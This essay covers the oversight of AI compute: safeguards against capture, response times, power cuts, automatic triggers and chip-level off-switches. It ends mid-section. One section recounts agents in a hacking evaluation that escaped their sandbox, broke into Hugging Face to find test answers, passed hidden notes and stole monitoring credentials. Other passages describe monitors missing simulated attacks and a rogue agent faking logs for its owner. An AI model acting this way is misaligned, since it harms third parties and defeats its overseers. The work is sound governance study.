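# Safeguards against abuse and speed in emergencies in the oversight of AI compute

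## What compute oversight is and why its overseers are limited

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute oversight is the attempt to govern AI by tracking who holds those chips, setting conditions on what they run and, in the bolder proposals, switching them off. Its usual target is the training run, a continuous computation lasting days to months that produces or improves a model. An overseer is any body with the power to monitor, permit or stop the use of compute, whether a national regulator, an international agency or a cloud company acting under orders. Many designers of such regimes distrust the overseers nearly as much as they do the developers, so they also restrict what an overseer can do to a chip, how many parties must agree first, and what anyone may learn in the process. These restrictions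 guard against abuse, but they could also delay an overseer that has good reason to act quickly.

### Why chips are the control point

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once somebody publishes a training method, nobody can withdraw it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing it. Compute is detectable, because large-scale computing needs big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them.

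Frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models, is hard to hide because of its scale. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that it takes 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The most capable systems take months to train and use a large share of a company's computing power during that time, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the size class that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Overseeing AI chips would hardly involve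 phones and laptops, since data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of even the high-end chips manufactured in 2022.

Control over chips matters much less once a training run is over. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 GPUs to train can run on a handful. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a single drive. Nobody can prove to a suspicious rival that every copy has been deleted. Stopping a run while it is under way is therefore far more useful than intervening the day after it ends.

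Compute is also becoming less effective as a control point. Barnett gives estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year, so the rate is very uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, which leaves no single site for a regulator to switch off. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. For now, the vast majority of AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

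### The tools

Reporting is the most ordinary tool. Cloud providers, the firms that rent out chips, already log chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing, and a government can require them to report their largest customers. The United States introduced a similar requirement through Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, then revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari notes that these schemes all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, which no government has an independent technical way to check.

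Licensing goes further by requiring the developer to get permission before the run begins. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, developers notify a government or an international body, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before providing the chips.

The most ambitious tools are built into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, "guarantee" processor that can verify what the chip does and, optionally, block what the rules forbid. Little of this exists yet. Ansari rates hardware off-switches and remote disablement as still in need of research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus another 4 years before enough chips carry the mechanisms. Expert opinion in the UN brief ranges from two years and tens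 of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Until such tools are in place, an overseer who wants to stop a run has to get the data centre's operators to do it.

### Capture, and the case for having no switch

Capture occurs when those who hold or influence an oversight power use it for their own private, partisan or national ends. It takes three forms, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

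The textbook kind of capture is capture by industry, in which the overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. A captured licensing office can appear diligent while imposing conditions on a newcomer that only a giant can meet. It can also see a worrying run at a favoured company and let it continue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a hardware governance mechanism owned by a single vendor may entrench the companies that already dominate.

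A government captures oversight when it uses it against rivals or critics. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the guarantee-processor proposal, describes a simple way this could happen. If every chip needed its own signed operating licence from the local government, that would help against smuggling, but it would also let the government cut off any user it chose. States can also do this to each other through neutral-looking rules, such as one that slows down a type of chip used mostly by one country. After the June 2026 order against the AI company Anthropic, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that the US government can suspend a developer's flagship product with little warning.

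A disgruntled employee or an intruder with a stolen key could misuse an oversight system even if the institution running it is not corrupt. Sastry and colleagues worry that malicious actors could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure, and so could a misaligned AI system, even though the switch is meant to protect people from such systems. Security hardware of this sort has gone wrong before. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes the Clipper chip, a device from the US National Security Agency that was supposed to increase security but contained a back door for government officials and had severe vulnerabilities.

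Decentralists conclude from all this that nobody should have the power to switch off AI compute. A body with that power could also switch off whatever depends on compute, which every year includes more of the work of laboratories, hospitals, newspapers and opposition campaigns. Its founders may be decent people, but the power outlasts them, and a later abuser could inherit it. Outside checks work only while critics can organise, which takes computers, so a severe enough abuse would remove the means of correcting it. History supports this concern. Sastry and colleagues, who see real promise in compute governance, concede that centralised power has entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions, at times catastrophically. People in other countries would be exposed too. Ross Douthat argues in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues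 for sovereignty* (2026) that if the world's economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, Washington will control the on-off switch for everyone. On the decentralists' view, the global "Compute Pause Button" that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for is about the most dangerous object anyone could build, because one mistake or theft would affect the whole world at once. They would rather have many scattered defenders, in the spirit of *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which imagines wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis catching a new epidemic early.

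This is a strong argument, but it assumes that having no switch is possible. A few companies already control the supply of chips and the largest data centres, so much of the switch exists whether or not anyone writes rules for it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that governments will impose some form of oversight anyway if they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. If so, the choice is between restrained overseers and unrestrained ones. Decentralists who think that belief would be mistaken have no reason to be satisfied by this, but it explains why so much design work has gone into restraints.

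### Three limits on the overseers

A narrow affordance is a technical power that its designers have restricted to a few specified actions, as opposed to general remote control. Take a region lock. A chip shuts itself down unless it can confirm that it is close to an approved server. Whoever owns the servers can decide where chips work, but cannot tell one device in the area from its neighbour. The target here is a government that wants to punish a particular rival or critic, and the limit also shrinks what a thief gains from stolen access. (A critic who owns the only data centre in the region gets less comfort from it.)

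A k-of-n rule means that at least k of n key-holders must agree before an action takes effect. A key-holder is a party whose formal vote or cryptographic signature (a digital seal that others cannot feasibly forge) counts towards the total. With five governments and k set at three, a chip would accept a new restriction only after three of them had signed it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose requiring a quorum of this kind for every change to the software that enforces rules on the chip. The rule is meant to stop a government from acting alone, and it also stops an insider or intruder who has obtained one key. It is weaker against industry, because a company that wants to avoid a restriction needs only n − k + 1 key-holders to withhold their agreement, which in the example is three.

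A disclosure limit restricts what overseers may learn about a computation or share with others. Sastry and colleagues sketch the extreme case, a one-bit report of whether the computation complied with the rules. An overseer who receives only that bit cannot use the system to spy on a government's critics or pass one company's training methods to a competitor. The limit therefore guards against capture by governments and one form of capture by industry, and it reduces the information a dishonest employee could steal.

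These limits do little about an overseer who is too fond of a company to stop it. For that problem, Sastry and colleagues list older, less technical remedies: inspectors general, judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reporting.

### When a limit costs time

Response time is the time from the first sign of danger to the confirmed stop of the run. A limit lengthens it only if the response has to wait for the limit to be satisfied. Suppose engineers need ten hours to work out what a run is doing, and key-holders need four hours to vote on stopping it. The k-of-n rule adds no time if the key-holders can deliberate while the engineers work, or if they have already voted to authorise stops of exactly this type. It adds four hours if they can start only once the engineers have reported.

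The effect of requiring several parties to agree also depends on what they must agree to. Sastry and colleagues describe a shared "start switch", where a large run may begin only after every party has signed. One worried party can block a new run by withholding its signature, but it can't stop a run already under way unless the permission expires and needs renewing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a licence that keeps a device running as long as any one of several major states signs, so all of them must withhold their signatures to shut it down. The start switch would let a party act faster in an emergency, but only because it gives every party a veto over everyone else's research.

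When people can foresee a danger, they can agree beforehand on a test, who gets to see the result and how to respond. Petrie and colleagues suggest chips that require regular capability tests during training and block further training once a score passes a threshold, without anyone having to convene a meeting. They admit that making such tests hard to cheat is an open problem, but this doesn't affect how quickly the chips can respond.

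A novel dangerous run is a training run that is dangerous in a way the existing rules and triggers were not designed for. Some such runs should be expected, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release. For the same reason, regulators use the amount of compute as a stand-in for risk, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains. But a compute threshold can miss capable models. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a "student" that is nearly as capable but stays under the regulatory threshold. A run could also pass every required test because no one had thought to test for the ability that made it dangerous.

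All three limits can hinder oversight of such a run at once. The one-bit report correctly reads "compliant" because the run has broken no rule. The overseers' few permitted actions may not include the one they need. The key-holders have no standing decision to apply and must be persuaded, on little evidence, of something none of them has seen before.

One way to write rules for dangers that nobody can name is to ban large computations by default. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a regime, perhaps after a major incident, that bans all computations above a moderate size and then adds exceptions for kinds that people have learned are safe. A novel run above the limit would be blocked without an emergency decision because no exception would cover it. But the ban would also delay every harmless new idea that needs a large run, and dangerous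 runs may come to fit under the limit as algorithms improve.

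## Working out how much time there is and how preparation saves it

Without a ban on large computations, somebody has to notice a novel dangerous run and stop it in time. A regime has time for a particular safeguard if it can still complete its response, with the safeguard in place, in the time available. Designers can roughly estimate both the response time and the time available.

### The five stages of a response

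A response has five stages. First, a monitor or a person detects a sign that something is wrong. People then judge what the sign means and whether it justifies a stop. Whoever holds the power to authorise the stop does so, and operators execute it by killing jobs, revoking credentials or cutting power. Finally, somebody confirms that the run has ended and isn't continuing from a copy elsewhere. If each stage waits for the one before, the response time is the sum of the times for all five.

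The limits on overseers act mainly on the middle stages. A disclosure limit slows judging, because the people who must interpret an odd reading see less of the computation. It can also slow detection for an overseer who has only the one-bit compliance report. A k-of-n rule slows authorising. A narrow affordance can obstruct execution, because the hardware may not permit the action the overseers have agreed on. Detection depends more on good monitors and on staff who report what they see, and confirmation depends on an accurate inventory of chips and copies. A regime with no limits on overseers could therefore still be slow.

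### What the clock allows

The length of a training run, T, follows from four numbers. C is the total number of operations the run needs, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip, and u the utilisation, meaning the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve in practice:

T = C / (N × s × u)

A training run of 5×10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4×10^19 useful operations per second, so the run takes 1.25×10^7 seconds. A developer with a million such chips would finish in about 14.5 days.

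| | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole run | 145 days | 14.5 days |
| Time left when the run is 90% complete | 14.5 days | 35 hours |
| Latest point at which a 48-hour approval can start and still beat the end of the run | 98.6% complete | 86% complete |

If someone notices the danger when the run is 90% complete, a 48-hour approval arrives in time in the slow case but 13 hours after the run ends in the fast case. The 48 hours cover only the authorising stage, so the real margin is smaller than the table shows.

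These are round numbers. A speed of 10^15 operations per second is about right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and faster chips shorten a run just as extra chips do. Developers have tended to use new hardware for bigger runs instead of shorter ones, which is why frontier runs still last months. But they could use it to shorten runs, and a committee would not be able to meet any sooner as a result.

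The deadline for acting can also fall before the end of the training run. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, throughout the run. A checkpoint from 90% of the way through may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a thief could take one without waiting for the run to end. Much of today's training also consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks, often with real software tools, and receives rewards for success. A model can do damage during this stage of training.

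When a system is already acting, each hour of delay can add harm, whereas stopping an ordinary training run a day later makes little difference, provided that the run has not ended and nobody has copied the weights. The most important deadline for stopping an acting system is the moment it spreads to machines nobody is watching, and nobody can calculate that deadline from the number of chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, while a system remains inside data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers.

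### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model tries to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own. They got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

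According to the technical report OpenAI published that August, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The research institute METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called the attack the first real-world case of loss of control, though its immediate consequences were limited.

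The signs went back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. By 26 May they were using the same server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a security monitor flagged agents probing the research network. The on-call staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network. The staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

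On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found an administrator account that no human had authorised, took the server offline, rebuilt it, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet. They first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several clusters. (In Hugging Face's own reconstruction, in the timeline that Fortune (2026) published, the attack started on 9 July.) The attack ended on 13 July, and a 48-hour approval procedure begun at the first command would have finished that afternoon.

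When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it. At 12:03 on 19 July an OpenAI monitor flagged odd use of credentials inside OpenAI's network, where the agents had gone next. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and had blocked all new ExploitGym launches by the end of that day. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using any model from the same family as the one mainly responsible was down, but they found and shut down one more copy on 29 July.

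Judging took the longest. Twenty-two days passed between the June alert and the first stops, and for most of that time OpenAI had the evidence it needed. Detection also failed, because nearly eight days passed between the first command on Hugging Face's servers and the alert of 19 July. Confirmation took another ten days. Authorising should have taken no time, because OpenAI owned the evaluation and needed no outside vote, but it later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that staff had not been sure who could.

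OpenAI's response was slow even though none of the three limits held it back. The limits can still hamper an emergency response. OpenAI's responders could look at anything they liked and still misjudged what they saw, partly because the leaders who handled the July outage never learned why the message board mattered. An outside overseer subject to a disclosure limit would start out about as badly informed as those leaders were.

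Safeguards against abuse hindered the victim's investigation in a small way. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to go through more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack code from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and did in hours what usually takes days. It now advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

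OpenAI's new procedure targets the judging stage. A monitor reads the models' actions and chain of thought (the written reasoning they produce as they work), and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to terminate runs if nobody answers the page. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

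OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may slightly overstate how well the monitor works, because the investigation that produced it also taught OpenAI what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Cutting the power

OpenAI wanted to stop its agents and had direct access to the machines. A government has a harder job when the operator refuses or cannot be reached. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines whether US authorities could simply cut the electricity, as people often assume. It ranks the possible responses from the most precise to the crudest.

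| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
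| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnect from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent moves abroad |

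The lower rungs matter only once the upper ones have failed. The upper rungs can fail because the developer won't act, because it can't, because the system has turned the developer's own monitoring against the developer, or because people can't agree quickly enough that the situation is serious enough to act. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system might deliberately cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

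Their test case is deliberately undramatic, because officials might ignore the law in a civilisational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while giving its owner false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent. Everyone would like it shut down, and its hardware is in an identifiable building.

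Colgan and colleagues conclude that even here, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. The realistic route is a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for quickly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people far away, and that an agent might copy itself elsewhere during the legal dispute. The paper lists five ways an order could fail. Officials may be unable to find the machines. Cutting the grid connection may not shut down the building, since in two recent events data centres lost their grid supply and kept running on backup power. The other ways involve legal and institutional uncertainty about who may order what.

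Colgan and colleagues consider only models in use. A frontier training run is easier to find, but the backup generators and the gaps in the law remain obstacles, and a power cut would only pause the run because the developer could restart it from the last checkpoint. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends energy controls as an extra layer that fails in different ways from controls on chips or labs. This is a fair argument, but it supports spotting big runs by their power draw more than it supports stopping them at short notice.

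Whether authorisation or execution delays a response more depends on whether the operator is willing to comply and the site is known. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry the decision out. For an unwilling operator, they are probably right. Five governments can vote in four hours, but if the data centre has no legal duty to obey them, their vote only starts a court case. With a willing operator and a known site, approval can take longer than execution. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls such as switches that turn off the chips. If such a switch exists and the operator will use it, execution might take minutes, while approval could take 48 hours. Shortening the vote therefore achieves little until there is a settled duty to obey it, and any statute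 meant to create that duty, including the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, has to specify who turns off what.

### Automatic triggers

Preparation saves time in an emergency because some of the work is done beforehand. Its most complete form is an automatic trigger, such as the proposed chip that blocks further training once a test score passes a threshold, because no time is then spent judging whether to act or authorising the action.

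The best-known example comes from stock markets. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall too far. Under the present rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The breakers tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time without much trouble.

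China's version lasted four trading days. From the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index triggered a 15-minute halt and a 7% fall ended the day's trading. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. The usual explanation is a "magnet effect": as prices approached the threshold, traders hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, and their selling triggered the halt. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left hardly any room for calm trading once the market reopened.

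A trigger on AI training could have its own magnet effect. A developer who knows that a certain test score will block further training has a reason to keep the model's score just below that level, or to copy the weights somewhere safe as the score climbs. Keeping the threshold secret would help prevent this, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check that the overseers apply the trigger fairly.

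False alarms would delay training only slightly. An hour's pause is 0.03% of a 145-day run, and one such pause a week would take up about 0.6% of the developer's time, however many chips it had. OpenAI has voluntarily accepted a much longer delay. *OpenAI's Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, which is about as long as the entire million-chip run above. False alarms matter more when the same data centre also serves finished models to customers. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and an hour without a model would be a serious problem for a water company or hospital that relies on it. A trigger that stops one training job is therefore much easier to defend than one that shuts down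 the whole data centre.

More fundamentally, automatic triggers help least with novel dangers, for which nobody has chosen a measurement or a threshold. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because nearly everything that can go wrong in a market shows up in prices, so a circuit breaker can halt trading whether the cause is a war, a virus or a software bug. AI training has no comparable measure. The error rate developers watch during a run falls smoothly whether the model is learning chemistry or how to deceive its testers.

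The nearest substitute is a set of general symptoms, such as unexplained network traffic, an administrator account that nobody created, or a sensor that stops reporting. Symptoms like these appeared at OpenAI. If the alert of 27 June had automatically stopped the evaluation, it would have done so two weeks before the first command on Hugging Face's servers. But that might only have delayed the agents. The July outage was in effect an accidental stop, and the agents were back on the internet about a day after the evaluations resumed, because the people who restarted them had fixed the flaw they knew about but had not understood what the agents were doing. A trigger can halt a run without anyone understanding the problem, but restarting the run safely requires a diagnosis, which takes longest when the danger is new.

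Monitors built on AI can look for a wider range of symptoms, and companies are relying on them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines four automated layers that come before any human response. An automatic trigger that can stop a conversation already operates on customers' agents, though *OpenAI's Misalignment monitoring* warns that it may miss problems and may flag legitimate activity. It is hard to know how much such monitors miss. *Axios' The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of the monitoring that Anthropic used around its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Of 40 simulated attacks, 20 escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The test included only attacks that somebody had thought of, and a model that is becoming good at, say, designing pathogens may show no misbehaviour for a monitor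 to find.

### Authority given in advance

Even if nobody can describe a danger in advance, a regime can still decide who may act on it. The United States did this for nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. Only the president could order their use, but he might die in the first minutes of an attack or be out of reach. President Eisenhower therefore authorised a few senior commanders to use them if an attack was under way and they could not reach him in time. The government kept this arrangement, called pre-delegation, secret for decades.

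The political scientist Peter Feaver described this tension in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) as the "always/never" problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. Pre-delegation helps with "always", since killing the president no longer prevents retaliation, but it puts more people in a position to start a war by mistake. Coded locks on the weapons help with "never", but they add a step that could fail when the weapons are needed.

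A power to stop AI training should likewise always work against a real danger and never be used against a rival or a critic. But a mistaken nuclear launch cannot be undone, whereas a developer whose run is wrongly paused for a day can resume it, having lost a day. That is a reason to put more weight on "always" than nuclear planners did, and to let quite junior people order a pause, as long as it is short and covers one run. The argument weakens as pauses get longer or broader. It also fails if an official renews a one-day pause every morning, or pauses a newspaper's servers just once, the day before an election.

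OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a delegation of this kind. It suits novel dangers better than an automatic trigger does, because the responders don't have to recognise the danger, only be unable to rule one out. On 27 June the on-call staff considered whether to stop the evaluation and decided that they did not need to. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false in order to continue the evaluation.

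They might not have got it right, because they had a true and reassuring explanation that agents in a hacking test were hacking. A responder in a hurry could have called that a false positive. The rule needs to define "false positive" so that a familiar cause isn't enough to clear activity that has gone outside its permitted bounds.

Pre-delegation is also simpler inside one company than among several governments that distrust each other. Each government's delegates would be on-call key-holders whom it trusts to sign on its behalf at short notice.

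### Drills

Nobody will know how long the five stages take until somebody has tried them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman, Henry Wu and colleagues, published by the US research institute RAND, treats loss of control as an emergency to prepare for. Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from this report, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In fields with a longer history of emergencies, people prepare by rehearsing. Their exercises range from tabletop ones, in which officials talk through a scenario, to live ones, in which they evacuate the building.

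A tabletop exercise exposes confusion over judging and authorising well. If OpenAI had rehearsed a sandbox escape in May, someone would probably have asked which team hears about strange notes on the package server, and who can stop an evaluation at the weekend. Execution and confirmation need a live test, because a step that works on paper can fail in practice. The two sites that stayed on through their backup power showed that cutting the grid connection does not always stop a data centre, and it is far better to learn that from an accident or a drill than during an attack. By the arithmetic above, a live drill that stops a real training run for an hour costs almost nothing compared with the run.

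In drills, people rehearse only the emergencies they can imagine. Outsiders help with this. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had identified. Organisers can also give responders evidence that fits no scenario in the manual and time how long they argue over it. This lets responders practise judging a novel danger, which can't be replaced by a trigger.

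How quickly people can respond also depends on when an alert arrives. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the last at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. A regulator that promises a decision from its key-holders within 48 hours should check whether it can reach them at such times.

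## Deciding what overseers are able to do

In an emergency, a key-holder can order only what the operator or the hardware can carry out. If the operator refuses, the key-holder has to rely on the hardware, and chip makers must have built any controls into it years earlier. Two proposed designs show what controls they could build, and how much of the restraint on overseers they could put into the chips.

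### The guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a scheme that seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this guarantee processor, which keeps signed receipts of the work. Suppose three devices contribute X, Y and Z operations to a partly trained model. Their guarantee processors attach those figures to the result, and the next one adds them up, so the running total follows the model from chip to chip. The processor can then enforce rules with little extra machinery, for example by blocking any step that would take the total past a permitted limit.

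If somebody breaks into the case, a separate circuit wipes the chip's secret keys and, in a stricter version, blows microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody, including overseers, can trigger it remotely. They also want the whole design to be open source, and *Part II* of the flexHEG reports (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) requires that it have no hidden back doors for surveillance or control.

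The rules sit in the guarantee processor's firmware, its low-level software, and owners have to install a new version at set intervals, for example every three months. A device that misses the deadline stops working or falls back to a restricted mode, so owners can't stay on old rules indefinitely. But the interval also determines how quickly a new rule reaches a developer who doesn't want it. If overseers write an emergency rule the day after an update, an unwilling owner can keep using the old rules for nearly three months. That is long enough for six of the 14.5-day runs in the earlier example, or about 60% of the 145-day run. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III* of the series that the earliest versions might last only a month, and that intervals may have to shrink again if AI development speeds up. A month is still about twice as long as the 14.5-day run.

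### Off-switches inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes something simpler and blunter. Designers would scatter thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the chip, each in charge of something the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its part of the chip switched off.
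2. The block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid for that number only.
4. The block checks the signature against a key wired into the silicon and raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block switches its part of the chip off again.

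A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the silicon in an Nvidia H100. Petrie does not specify who the authoriser should be.

The blocks turn a chip off by withholding permission, and flexHEG's operating licences do the same. They don't rely on an order to stop, because the owner controls the cable and could block the order. Petrie and colleagues call expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, but a refusal takes effect only when the current licence runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down a data centre. With a three-day licence, the chips could run for up to three days after an overseer refuses to renew, long enough for the million-chip developer to complete a fifth of its run. Twelve-hour licences would cut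 the wait to twelve hours at most, but then a twelve-hour fault at the licensing office would stop everyone's chips. An attacker who destroyed every signing key would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie wants backup keys in several places.

Because the chips have zero allowance at power-on, even a brief power cut would have the useful side effect of cancelling whatever allowance they had left. The developer could not then restart from the last checkpoint without new licences.

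### What existed by late 2026

According to Ansari, neither design had a working prototype in April 2026, although the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add built-in guarantee hardware to the leading chips, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the hardware would displace unprotected chips at the frontier some time between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Parts that technicians can add to existing chips, or changes to firmware alone, would arrive sooner but give weaker protection against anyone with physical access. In the meantime, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, older chips would keep running for years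 with few or no guarantees.

Licensing a chip's functions is a more familiar idea than the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, a commercial service that sells customers licences to unlock features of processors they already own.

Lawmakers have been more interested in locating chips than in switching them off. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting smuggling. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept periodic audits as a mechanism.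 The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location checks won't stop a training run, but Petrie and colleagues expect export controls to be one of the main reasons secure hardware gets into data centres, where governments could later put it to other uses.

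### Verification, rules and discretion

What overseers could do with flexHEG depends on how they configure it, and Aarne and Petrie describe three arrangements.

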